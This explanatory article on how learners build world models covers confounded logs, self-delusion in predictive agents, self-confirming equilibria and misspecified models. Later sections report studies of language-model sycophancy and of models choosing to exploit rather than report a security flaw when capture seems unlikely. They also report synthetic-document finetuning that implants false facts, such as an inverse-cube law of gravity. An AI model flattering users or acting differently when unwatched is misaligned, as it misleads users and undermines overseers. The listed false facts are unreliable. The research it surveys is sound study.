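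They then trained networks on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. A linear function of the joint angles explained up to 95 percent of the variation in the learned codes when the angles wandered randomly, but never more than 50 percent when the images came from an agent trained to reach targets. The codes learned from the agent's images still contained information about the angles, and a linear function of the code could explain about 80 percent of the variation in each angle at the best spacing between images. But the code mixed the angles in a way that made planning worse, because straight paths between two codes corresponded to inefficient detours of the real arm. Planning with the network trained on random movement worked about as well as planning with the true angles.

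This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a goal, because the agent's movements also broke several of the theorem's assumptions. For example, the two joints moved at different speeds and ran into their limits. Klindt and colleagues still conclude that data for this kind of training should come from something close to a random walk. Their theorem covers only the state and leaves open how to learn the effects of actions.

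Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that actions can also help a learner identify the state. The learner can recover each hidden variable separately, up to relabelling and (possibly nonlinear) rescaling, instead of only up to a rotation that may mix the variables. This requires 2*d* + 1 actions that change how the system works in sufficiently different ways, where *d* is the number of hidden variables.

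Besides being numerous enough, the actions in the Gaussian case have to change how noisy the transitions are as well as where they lead on average. The system *z*′ = 0.5*z* + 0.4*a* + noise would fail the noise condition even if the agent tried every action, because its noise is always the same. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which guarantees recovery only up to rotation or reflection.

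An assumption can sometimes substitute for trying additional actions. In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating demonstrations. The robot's model has to predict the whole scene, including the tablecloth, but only the blocks and the gripper determine the right movement. A model that bases the robot's actions on hidden variables mixing the blocks with the tablecloth fits the demonstrations equally well. Cheng and colleagues prove that the robot can separate the two if, among other conditions, each part of its action depends on no more hidden variables than necessary. As with the simplicity prior, the designer has to add this preference because the demonstrations don't supply it.

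### A hidden cause of the action

A record can mislead a learner about actions that people took thousands of times, as well as about actions that nobody took.

Suppose half the machines in a factory have a fault. The operators can hear it, and they intervene on 90 percent of the machines with the fault but only 10 percent of the machines without it. An intervention lowers the chance of failure from 60 to 40 percent for a machine with the fault and from 10 to 5 percent for one without. The log lists interventions and failures, but not faults. These are the expected numbers for 2,000 machines.

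| | No intervention | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 60 of 100 fail | 360 of 900 fail |
| Sound machines | 90 of 900 fail | 5 of 100 fail |
| All machines, as logged | 15% fail | 36.5% fail |
| If every machine got this treatment | 35% fail | 22.5% fail |

The logged failure rate is much higher with an intervention than without one because operators intervene mostly on machines that already have a fault. The fault is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome.

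A model with no hidden cause, in which intervening raises the failure rate from 15 to 36.5 percent, fits the log exactly, but intervening actually lowers the failure rate. An agent that planned with this model would never intervene, and 35 percent of the machines would fail. That is worse than the 25.75 percent failure rate of the operators whose log it learned from, and always intervening would do better than either.

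A longer log wouldn't distinguish this model from the true one, but the log does limit what the failure rate could be under each policy. Of the 1,000 machines that received an intervention, 365 failed. If the operators had also intervened on the other 1,000, anywhere from none to all of those might have failed, so always intervening could lead to a failure rate between 18.25 and 68.25 percent. For never intervening, the range is 7.5 to 57.5 percent. Because the ranges overlap, the log isn't enough to determine which policy is better.

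If the agent tried its policy of never intervening, it would soon discover that its model was wrong, because 35 percent of the machines would fail instead of 15. But it still wouldn't know that interventions help, because the range for always intervening would remain 18.25 to 68.25 percent.

Like the technician who could see the water in the tank, the operators chose their actions using something that isn't in the record. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which a record shows the effects of actions:

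- Consistency: the outcome in the record is the one that the action would produce if the agent chose it.
- Exchangeability: given the history, the choice of action carries no information about how things would have turned out under each action.
- Positivity: every action that the agent considers had some chance of appearing in the record after that history.

The policy *a* = *z* fails positivity but satisfies the other two conditions. The factory log satisfies positivity, with a thousand examples of each choice, but fails exchangeability because an intervention is a sign of a fault. Recording a wider range of actions would fix a failure of positivity but not necessarily one of exchangeability. If the operators tried ten kinds of repair and still chose among them by ear, the log would still be confounded.

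Yu also proves that this ignorance can make some loss of performance unavoidable. In one family of environments with two actions, every learner that has only the record, even an unlimited record, does worse than the best policy in at least one of the environments. A single informative intervention removes the loss.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this distinction. *P*(failure | intervention), the failure rate among machines that received an intervention, is 36.5 percent. *P*(failure | do(intervention)), the rate that would result from intervening on every machine regardless of its condition, is 22.5 percent.

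If the log had included the fault, a learner could have calculated the second figure from the first kind of data. It would take the failure rate with an intervention separately for faulty and sound machines, then weight each by how common those machines are:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

The naive figure comes from weighting them by how common they are among the machines that got an intervention, which is 0.9 and 0.1.

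*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses the name Pearl Causal Hierarchy for the three levels of causal questions that Pearl distinguishes. The first level, seeing, covers the patterns in a record. The second, doing, covers the results of interventions. The third, imagining, covers questions such as whether a particular machine that failed after an intervention would have failed without it. A model used for planning has to be right on the second level, because the agent needs to know what would happen if it chose an action.

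*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that each level determines the ones below it, because watching a system is the special case of intervening on nothing. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the hierarchy is also "generically strict", which means that, outside exceptional cases, information from a lower level can't answer some questions on a higher one. This problem is therefore the normal case, whereas hidden Markov models were generically identifiable and caused trouble only in exceptional cases.

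The theorem still allows a learner to calculate particular effects from a record, as in the example with the logged fault. Researchers have complete methods for determining which effects can be calculated given a causal structure. But the learner has to start with that structure, because it can't tell from the log that faults cause interventions or that there are no further causes.

*The Causal Description Gap* also measures how much information can be missing. It constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about the record, but answering every question about interventions requires a description whose length grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data would not supply the missing information.

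*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in systems of yes-or-no variables, disagreement between models that fit the same data sets a minimum error rate for a learner. Suppose two such models disagree on 20 percent of the possible interventions. On each of those, the learner's answer can match only one model. Its error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least 20 percent, so under one of them it is wrong at least 10 percent of the time. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit. More data doesn't lower this minimum if the circumstances that would distinguish the models never occur in the data.

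Learned models are usually tested for accuracy on examples held back from training, but this test can't detect this kind of error. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink followed the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26 percent of cases. Labels based on hue alone differed from the shape-based labels just as often.

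### Uncertainty that more data does not reduce

An agent that knows its record may be confounded can keep several explanations of it. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call an explanation a compatible world if it reproduces the distribution of the logged data. A compatible world fully specifies the hidden causes, the policy that generated the data and the results of actions. The factory log has at least two compatible worlds, and the best policy in one is the opposite of the best policy in the other.

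| Failure rate | World with no hidden cause | World with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 15% | 35% |
| Always intervene | 36.5% | 22.5% |

Pace and colleagues divide the uncertainty about a policy's value into three parts. One comes from randomness in the environment and another from having too little data. The third, which they call delphic uncertainty, is the variance of the estimated value across worlds compatible with the data. If the two worlds in the table are equally likely, the standard deviation of the failure rate is 7 percentage points for always intervening and 10 for never intervening. More log entries would not change these figures.

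To estimate this uncertainty in practice, Pace and colleagues train several networks on the same data, each with its own hidden variable and with different priors and architectures. The agent then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action in proportion to how much the networks disagree about it.

They tested the method in a simulation of sepsis patients, in which doctors considered diabetes when choosing treatments but the data did not record it. The measured delphic uncertainty grew as diabetes had more influence on treatment, and more data did not reduce it. It was highest for drugs that raise blood pressure, the only treatment whose effects diabetes confounded in the simulation. The agent with the penalty chose better treatments than standard methods, especially when the confounding was strong.

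A second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. Pace and colleagues removed up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis, from the learner's data, then used the full data to estimate how well its policy would work. With all 14 removed, their method scored 62.2, compared with 59.6 for imitating the doctors and 59.3 for the standard method without their added penalty. With none removed, their method scored 67.6 and the standard method 68.2, a difference within the margin of error.

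The penalty makes an agent more cautious but gives it no information about which world it is in. In the factory, an agent that averages the two worlds expects a failure rate of 25 percent if it never intervenes and 29.5 percent if it always does, so it wrongly chooses never to intervene. If it subtracts a multiple of the success rate's variance from the expected success rate, it switches to the right choice once the multiplier is above about 8.8. If it instead prepares for the worst case, it goes back to the wrong choice, because the highest failure rate is 35 percent for never intervening and 36.5 percent for always intervening. The log is the same in all three cases, so the agent's choice depends on how the designer has it handle uncertainty.

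A set of trained networks also covers only some of the worlds compatible with the data. If every network missed the fault, their predictions would agree and the measured uncertainty would be low.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent can understand the hidden cause correctly and still go wrong if it treats its own actions like the recorded actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse agents built from sequence predictors, such as language models. A sequence predictor learns to continue recorded sequences of actions and observations, and it becomes an agent when it carries out the action it predicts an expert would take.

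In the example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A predictor that learns from the expert's record, without being told where the prize was, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. It also learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

Now the predictor itself picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its history. An expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there, so the predictor assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, as it would have if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

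The correction is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the observation that follows. The two ways of updating are

deluded: *P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

correct: *P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The extra factor *P*(*a* | θ) is the probability that the expert would have chosen this action. It belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, because the expert's choice is evidence about θ. When the agent acts without knowing θ, its choice provides no such evidence, so the factor should drop out, just as the policy dropped out of the likelihood ratio.

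The error can build up. Suppose a predictor has learned the correct model of the factory, including the fault, and now operates a single fault-free machine whose condition never changes. It starts with even odds that the machine is faulty. The human operators were nine times as likely to intervene on a faulty machine, so if the predictor happens to intervene, it raises its estimate of the odds of a fault to 9 to 1. It is then more likely to intervene again. After three interventions, its own actions have raised its estimate of the odds by a factor of 729.

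The machine's behaviour doesn't correct this quickly enough. After an intervention, 60 percent of faulty machines and 95 percent of sound ones would keep running, so if the machine keeps running, the odds of a fault should fall: they should be multiplied by 60/95, or 0.63. The deluded predictor multiplies this factor by 9 and gets 5.7, so evidence that the machine is sound makes the predictor more confident that it is faulty.

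Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the predictor, because it requires the odds of a fault to be multiplied by at most 1 on average. The predictor's first action multiplies them by either 9 or 1/9 with equal probability, which averages about 4.6. An agent's own actions can therefore lead it directly from a correct model to a false belief about its environment, even without unlucky observations.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the correction depends on the causal order. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the record would be the same, but the agent would be right to expect the prize in whichever box it chose. A predictor that has learned only which actions and observations go together cannot tell these cases apart.

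The delusion doesn't arise if the agent can observe the hidden fact or infer it from its other observations. Otherwise, the agent can still act well by guessing a value of θ from its current beliefs, doing what the expert would do if that value were right, and learning only from the result. This method, called Thompson sampling, converges on the expert's policy under broad conditions.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same error could appear in a language model. When asked who wrote a research paper, the model guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually knew the right name, so the model treats its own answer as evidence that Maxwell is the author and then generates text supporting it.

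The effect appeared in a small network that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied at random. The network learned from experts who knew the full code and always entered it correctly. When it played by itself, it had to guess the five varying settings, but it predicted that its guesses would be right. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced a measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of correct solutions hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The network still had to guess, but it predicted more accurately how often its guesses would work.

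Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about the agent's own future actions. In a simple card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds win for certain. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes next. Every other sequence loses. A predictor learns from players who choose at random, then acts as it predicts a winning player would. Only a quarter of the random players who started with a diamond won, compared with half of those who started with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. The predictor therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because after a diamond it would choose two more diamonds and win. Its prediction is accurate for the players in its data, who chose their later cards at random, but doesn't account for how the predictor itself would play.

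Training the predictor on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The odds that it starts with a diamond double each round, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy if the original players tried every action in every situation. They suggest this is one reason language models become more capable when developers train them further on their own outputs. A larger predictor or more records of the same experts would not correct the problem, because the predictor already predicted the experts accurately.

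## How acting on a wrong model can keep it from being corrected

An agent that collects its own data can try actions that an existing record leaves out, but whether it does depends on its beliefs. Those beliefs determine which action looks best, the action determines what the agent observes, and the observations determine its next beliefs. A false belief can therefore persist if it leads the agent to avoid the actions that would show it to be false.

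### Giving up after one failure

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. The risky option pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the agent starts out considering every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the success rate is

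(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The agent is short-sighted, so it always takes the option with the higher expected reward on the next step. At first the two options look equally good, and it breaks the tie by trying the risky one. If this attempt fails, which happens 30 percent of the time, its estimate of the risky option's chance of success drops from 1/2 to 1/3. It then takes the safe option, which gives it no information about the risky one, so the estimate stays at 1/3. The agent never tries the risky option again and gets 0.2 less reward per step on average than it would by taking it.

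An early success doesn't rule out this outcome, because the agent gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes. Let *c* be the chance that they ever do. The first attempt fails with probability 0.3. If it succeeds, failures must equal successes and then outnumber them, and each of these steps has probability *c*. Therefore *c* = 0.3 + 0.7*c*², which gives *c* = 3/7. The agent ends up with the worse option in about 43 percent of runs.

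The agent applies Bayes' rule correctly, and its candidate models include the true one. Ville's inequality limits how far the observations are likely to move its beliefs from the truth, but here a small shift is enough to keep the agent wrong, because it stops collecting the observations that would reverse the shift.

### What patience can do

A far-sighted agent would also consider what it could learn from another attempt. After one failure, trying again lowers its expected immediate reward by 1/6, but might reveal an option worth taking from then on.

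Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this trade-off for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller picks from a finite set of prices to maximize total profit, giving less weight to later profits. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarize the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

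This also holds for the two options. Suppose the risky option has failed *k* times in a row and, generously, that one more attempt would reveal its exact success rate. Knowing that rate would raise the agent's expected reward by 1/((*k* + 2) × 2ᵏ⁺²) on every later step, but the attempt itself would lower it by *k*/(2(*k* + 2)). Another attempt therefore can't be worthwhile if the agent's whole future counts for fewer than *k* × 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps.

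If the agent values each step at 99 percent of the one before, all its future steps together count as much as 99 current ones. The threshold for *k* = 4 is 128, so the agent gives up after at most four straight failures. Its chance of giving up for good is at least 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If its future counted for a million steps, it might hold out for 16 straight failures, which have a probability of about 4 in a billion. Patience can make a permanent error very unlikely, but after enough straight failures, giving up is the right decision for any agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate.

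Learning can also stop while the agent is still unsure which model is right. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller with two candidate models of demand. At a price of *p*, the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9*p* in the first model and 0.8 − 0.3*p* in the second. A short-sighted seller who gives the second model a probability of two thirds maximizes expected revenue by charging exactly 1. Both models predict a 50 percent chance of a sale at that price, so the seller's results never change the probability it gives each model. The best price is about 0.78 if the first model is true and 1.33 if the second is. Charging 1 loses 8 percent of the possible revenue in the first case and 6 percent in the second.

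Harrison and colleagues show that a short-sighted seller's prices can drift towards such an uninformative price from other starting beliefs. They also prove that the seller finds the true model exponentially fast if the two predictions differ by at least some fixed amount at every price it sets.

### Decoys

Short-sighted agents don't always get stuck. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when they can get stuck. Their agent has a finite set of candidate models, one of which is true. It picks the model that best fits its past rewards, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that model.

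An agent can get stuck on what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a false model that makes an inferior action look best but correctly predicts that action's average reward. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one trial of each action, it has a positive chance of taking the decoy's action forever. If there is no decoy, the agent's average loss per step shrinks to zero, whatever data it starts with.

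In the two-option example, any model that gives the risky option a success rate below 0.5 is a decoy, because it makes the safe option look better and correctly predicts that option's payoff. Background knowledge could rule out all of these decoys. For example, if the agent knew that the two options' average payoffs add up to 1.2, it could subtract the safe option's 0.5 to get the risky option's 0.7.

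Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including ones where the average reward is a linear function of the action. The agent can do better if its circumstances vary widely and affect its rewards in a simple way. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be very small, so the theorem doesn't imply that getting stuck is common.

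### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Economists call the state in which such an agent ends up a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, consider players in a game who each respond as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. The players are in a self-confirming equilibrium if these beliefs are correct about everything that happens while they play this way. Their beliefs about what would happen after a move that nobody makes may be wrong, but no player observes anything that contradicts them.

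For a single agent, the environment takes the place of the other players. The agent that settles for the safe option is in a self-confirming equilibrium. The watering robot with the water model is also in one, as long as it never lifts the lid.

A false belief lasts longer when it favours what the agent already does than when it leads the agent to try something new. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions" and point out that their effects can differ. The agent that learned from the factory log to blame interventions for failures would discover its error soon after that belief led it to stop intervening.

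### Too afraid to look

AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, can have self-confirming beliefs even though it plans far ahead and gives every computable environment a positive prior probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can stop it from ever exploring.

A "dogmatic prior" combines an ordinary universal prior with an environment built around a policy π, which can be any computable policy, such as always sitting still. This environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else, an outcome called "hell". The dogmatic prior gives this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number, and gives the ordinary prior the rest.

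While AIXI follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so its belief that deviating leads to hell never changes. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99 percent sure of this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects any deviation to earn less than 0.01 on average. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than that.

Making AIXI more patient wouldn't help, because it doesn't expect to be able to use what it would learn. A much weaker belief in hell can have the same effect. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can safely get a reward of 0.5 per step and believes that the risky option would yield 0.7 per step if it didn't lead to hell. The agent will refuse the risky option if it thinks the probability of hell is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

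The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter describe such priors as the product of "unlucky or adversarial" choices of programming language. Their result shows that giving the true environment a positive probability isn't enough to make an agent act well, but it doesn't show that reasonable priors would paralyse the agent. Still, the choice of language matters more for acting than for predicting, because changing it can alter AIXI's behaviour completely and permanently but adds only a bounded number of errors to a universal predictor's total on a computable sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the agent's own Bayesian mixture.

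*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. That is good advice unless the environment contains a hell (a low-reward state the agent can't escape), because exploring could then lead the agent into it.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and can pull a lever once. Depending on the environment, the lever either raises the reward to 1 per step forever or reduces it to 0 forever, and the agent can find out which only by pulling it. No policy does well in both environments, because an agent that never pulls the lever may miss half the reward it could have received, and one that pulls it may lose all future reward.

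Thompson sampling handles this case badly. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the lever is good. Each time it draws a model from its beliefs, it has a 1 percent chance of drawing the one in which the lever is good, and if it does, it pulls the lever. Its beliefs don't change while it waits, so it is certain to pull the lever eventually, after 100 draws on average, even though it estimates a 99 percent chance that pulling it leads to ruin.

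An agent can correct a false fear of a reversible action by trying it, at the risk of one bad result. If the action is irreversible, trying it could correct the fear only after any damage was done, so the agent has to rely on its prior or on evidence from elsewhere, such as what happened to someone else who took a similar action.

### When the true model is missing

These agents would all learn the truth if they ran a test, because the true model is among their candidates. A misspecified agent, whose candidates don't include the true model, can try every action many times and still keep a false belief.

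Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a teacher who praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then observes a second one. The two performances are independent and the feedback has no effect, so students who do badly at first tend to do better the second time, and students who do well tend to do worse. The teacher believes that any average change comes from the feedback, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to hurt.

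In the example, the teacher is penalized for misleading feedback, such as criticizing a good performance. At one level of this penalty, the teacher ends up criticizing every performance up to one standard deviation above the average, or 84 percent of them. The criticized students improve by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the praised ones get worse by 1.53. The teacher keeps giving both kinds of feedback and observes every result, but more experience doesn't help because none of the teacher's candidate models allows performances to return to the average by themselves.

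The general definition needs a measure of how well a wrong model fits data that depend on the agent's own behaviour. Let π(*a*) be how often the agent takes action *a*, let *Q*(*y* | *a*) be the true probability of result *y* after that action, and let *Q*_θ(*y* | *a*) be its probability under model θ. The misfit of the model is

*K*(π, θ) = Σₐ π(*a*) Σ_y *Q*(*y* | *a*) ln[*Q*(*y* | *a*) / *Q*_θ(*y* | *a*)]

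This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each action, averaged over the agent's actions. The best-fitting models have the smallest *K*. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a model can be completely wrong about it without increasing *K*.

An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its policy is the best one given its beliefs and it believes only in models that best fit the data that policy produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has such an equilibrium. They also show that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, assuming small random variations in how much the learner likes each action.

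Behaviour may not settle on a single action. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one. It should always charge 2, which brings in 68 on average instead of 20. The seller believes that average sales are *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values, *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, are outside these ranges.

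If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3, which predicts 10 sales and a revenue of 100 at the higher price, so the seller wants to raise its price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts a revenue of more than 50 at the lower price, so it wants to lower its price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 of every 36 cases and 10 in the other. It then believes that it would sell 6.7 units at the higher price, more than three times the true number. It keeps selling less than this when it charges 10, but no other candidate line fits all the data better.

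| | True model available but untested | True model missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about the agent's usual actions | Correct in equilibrium | Can stay wrong |
| Effect of trying every action often enough | Reveals the true model | May leave a wrong model in place |
| Example | The agent that settles for the safe option | The teacher |

Leaving the true model out of those an agent considers doesn't always do harm. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a tax with rising rates but believes that every extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. If the worker fits a straight line with a free intercept to the tax bills, its slope gives the correct average rate on extra income at the worker's current effort. The right amount of work depends on that rate, so the worker chooses correctly despite having the wrong model. A worker who instead assumes that extra income is taxed at the average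 rate on all income underestimates the tax on extra income and works too much.

### A theory of flattery

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that some persistent faults, including sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong), are rational responses to a misspecified model.

In their derivation, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Users approve of agreement with probability *p*_S and of correction with probability *p*_H. The agent's candidate models treat agreement and honesty as opposites. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction must win it with probability 1 − θ. If the agent agrees a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

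θ* = π*p*_S + (1 − π)(1 − *p*_H)

The agent prefers to agree if θ* is above one half.

Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 80 percent of corrections, so honesty wins more approval. An agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, concludes that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and goes on correcting. The threshold is 75 percent. An agent that agrees more often than that will move towards always agreeing, even though it regularly sees users approve of its corrections at a higher rate.

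If both approval rates are below one half, the agent never settles, because whichever action it takes does badly and makes the other look good. The theory covers such cycles with a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability. A set of actions passes this test if each action in it is the best response to some belief that fits data from actions in the same set. Honesty is the only action that passes when users approve of most corrections and disapprove of most agreements. It isn't enough for users to approve of corrections more often than agreements.

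Xu and colleagues tested this on six models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a user stated a false belief, for example that the earth is flat, and the model chose between "agree" and "correct". It then received a random score of 1 or 0, with the odds set by the approval rate for its choice. The prompt contained an instruction to maximize user satisfaction and a record of the last ten rounds. The researchers ran 100 combinations of approval rates ten times each, for 50 rounds per run, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run. The models' parameters never changed, so they could learn only from the history in the prompt.

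| Approval rates | Theory | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correction above 50%, agreement below | Always corrects | Agreed very rarely |
| Agreement above 50%, correction below | Always agrees | Agreed nearly always |
| Both above 50% | Can settle on either | Varied widely between runs |
| Both below 50% | Alternates | Switched most often |

The results match the theory well, but a simpler learner would behave in much the same way. One such learner is the short-sighted agent from the two-option example, modified to estimate each action's approval rate separately and remember only the last ten rounds. It assumes that an action it doesn't remember trying wins approval half the time. If both actions usually win approval, it tends to stay with whichever it tries first. If both usually fail, it keeps switching. If only one wins approval more than half the time, it mostly chooses that one.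 This agent's candidate models include the truth, so the pattern in the table is not evidence of misspecification.

Xu and colleagues compare their results only with an agent that already knows both approval rates and always picks the higher one. The data rule out that agent but not one that has explored too little. A better test would force the model to correct the user in a fifth of the rounds, with approval rates of 60 percent for agreement and 80 percent for correction. The misspecified agent would arrive at θ* = 0.52 and still prefer to agree. An agent with separate estimates would learn, given enough rounds, that corrections are approved more often.

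### Deception under instructions

The second experiment is about deception. In each round, the model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it. An exploit earned 100 points if it went undetected and lost 100 if the model was caught. Exploiting earns more on average only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent.

In this theory, an agent can keep a wrong model because it cannot represent the true one or because its actions never test it. Suppose the true chance of being caught is 80 percent. An agent that can only consider chances up to 10 percent will raise its estimate to 10 percent after being caught many times, but no higher. It keeps exploiting because it expects to gain 80 points each time, although it loses 60 on average. An agent that can consider any chance from 10 to 90 percent would learn the truth by exploiting. But while it only reports, it gets no evidence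 against either a high or a low estimate, so its honesty depends on which one it happens to hold.

Xu and colleagues used prompts to give the same six models different ranges of belief about the risk of capture, and varied the true risk from 0 to 100 percent. With the overconfident prompt, the models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when capture was certain, while with the pessimistic prompt they almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told the models to estimate the risk from experience but keep their estimate between 10 and 60 percent. With this prompt, they exploited the flaw less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop completely once it passed 45 percent.

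These results are weak evidence about misspecification, because the researchers prompted the models for the behaviour they then observed. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10 percent and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows this instruction will ignore its captures, whether or not it can represent a higher risk. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, which changes its goal as well as its beliefs. The third group's occasional exploits can be explained by the limited history in the prompt, which no longer contained any captures after ten rounds of honest reports. A model could then try the exploit again without any record of how it had ended before.

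## What experiments show in trained neural networks

Ville's inequality limits how often the odds can turn against a true model. It doesn't apply to a trained neural network, because each training step overwrites the network's parameters and no such odds are kept.

### Why old evidence can stop counting

Suppose a network with a single parameter θ predicts whether a cake recipe calls for 350°F, the usual temperature, or 450°F. It assigns 450°F the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). After training on a million recipes, 1,000 of which called for 450°F, *p* is 0.001. The network then trains on new recipes that all call for 450°F. Each one raises θ by *η*(1 − *p*), where the learning rate *η* sets the step size. If *η* is 0.1, *p* passes one half after 79 recipes.

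A learner that kept count would raise its estimate from 0.1 percent to only 0.108 percent after those 79 recipes, and to about 4 percent after 40,000. Its estimate still reflects the million earlier recipes, whereas the network's update depends only on the current value of θ and the latest recipe. A Bayesian learner could also change its estimate quickly, but only if its candidate models included the possibility that baking habits had changed.

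Real networks have billions of parameters, so training on one subject can leave knowledge of other subjects intact. Finding out whether a set of documents can overwrite a particular correct belief requires an experiment.

### Forty thousand documents about a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a language model on made-up documents that present a false fact as true. The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds. A second language model generates ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises them. For each false fact, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages were included to make the model less likely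 to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

The 24 false facts came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
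| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The model had no information about the later events, so those five facts test whether training can fill a gap. The other 19 conflict with what the model had already learned, such as that Kansas voters rejected the amendment, so they test whether training can replace a correct belief with a wrong one.

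Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They measured it by testing whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, still affirms it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the way it represents true facts.

In the first group of tests, the questions didn't mention the false fact. A model trained on the false fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The trained models generally used their false facts in such tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregiously false. One model, trained on a false theory that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, built the theory into a trading algorithm. Another language model judged whether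 each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so the results cover only answers judged to fit one or the other.

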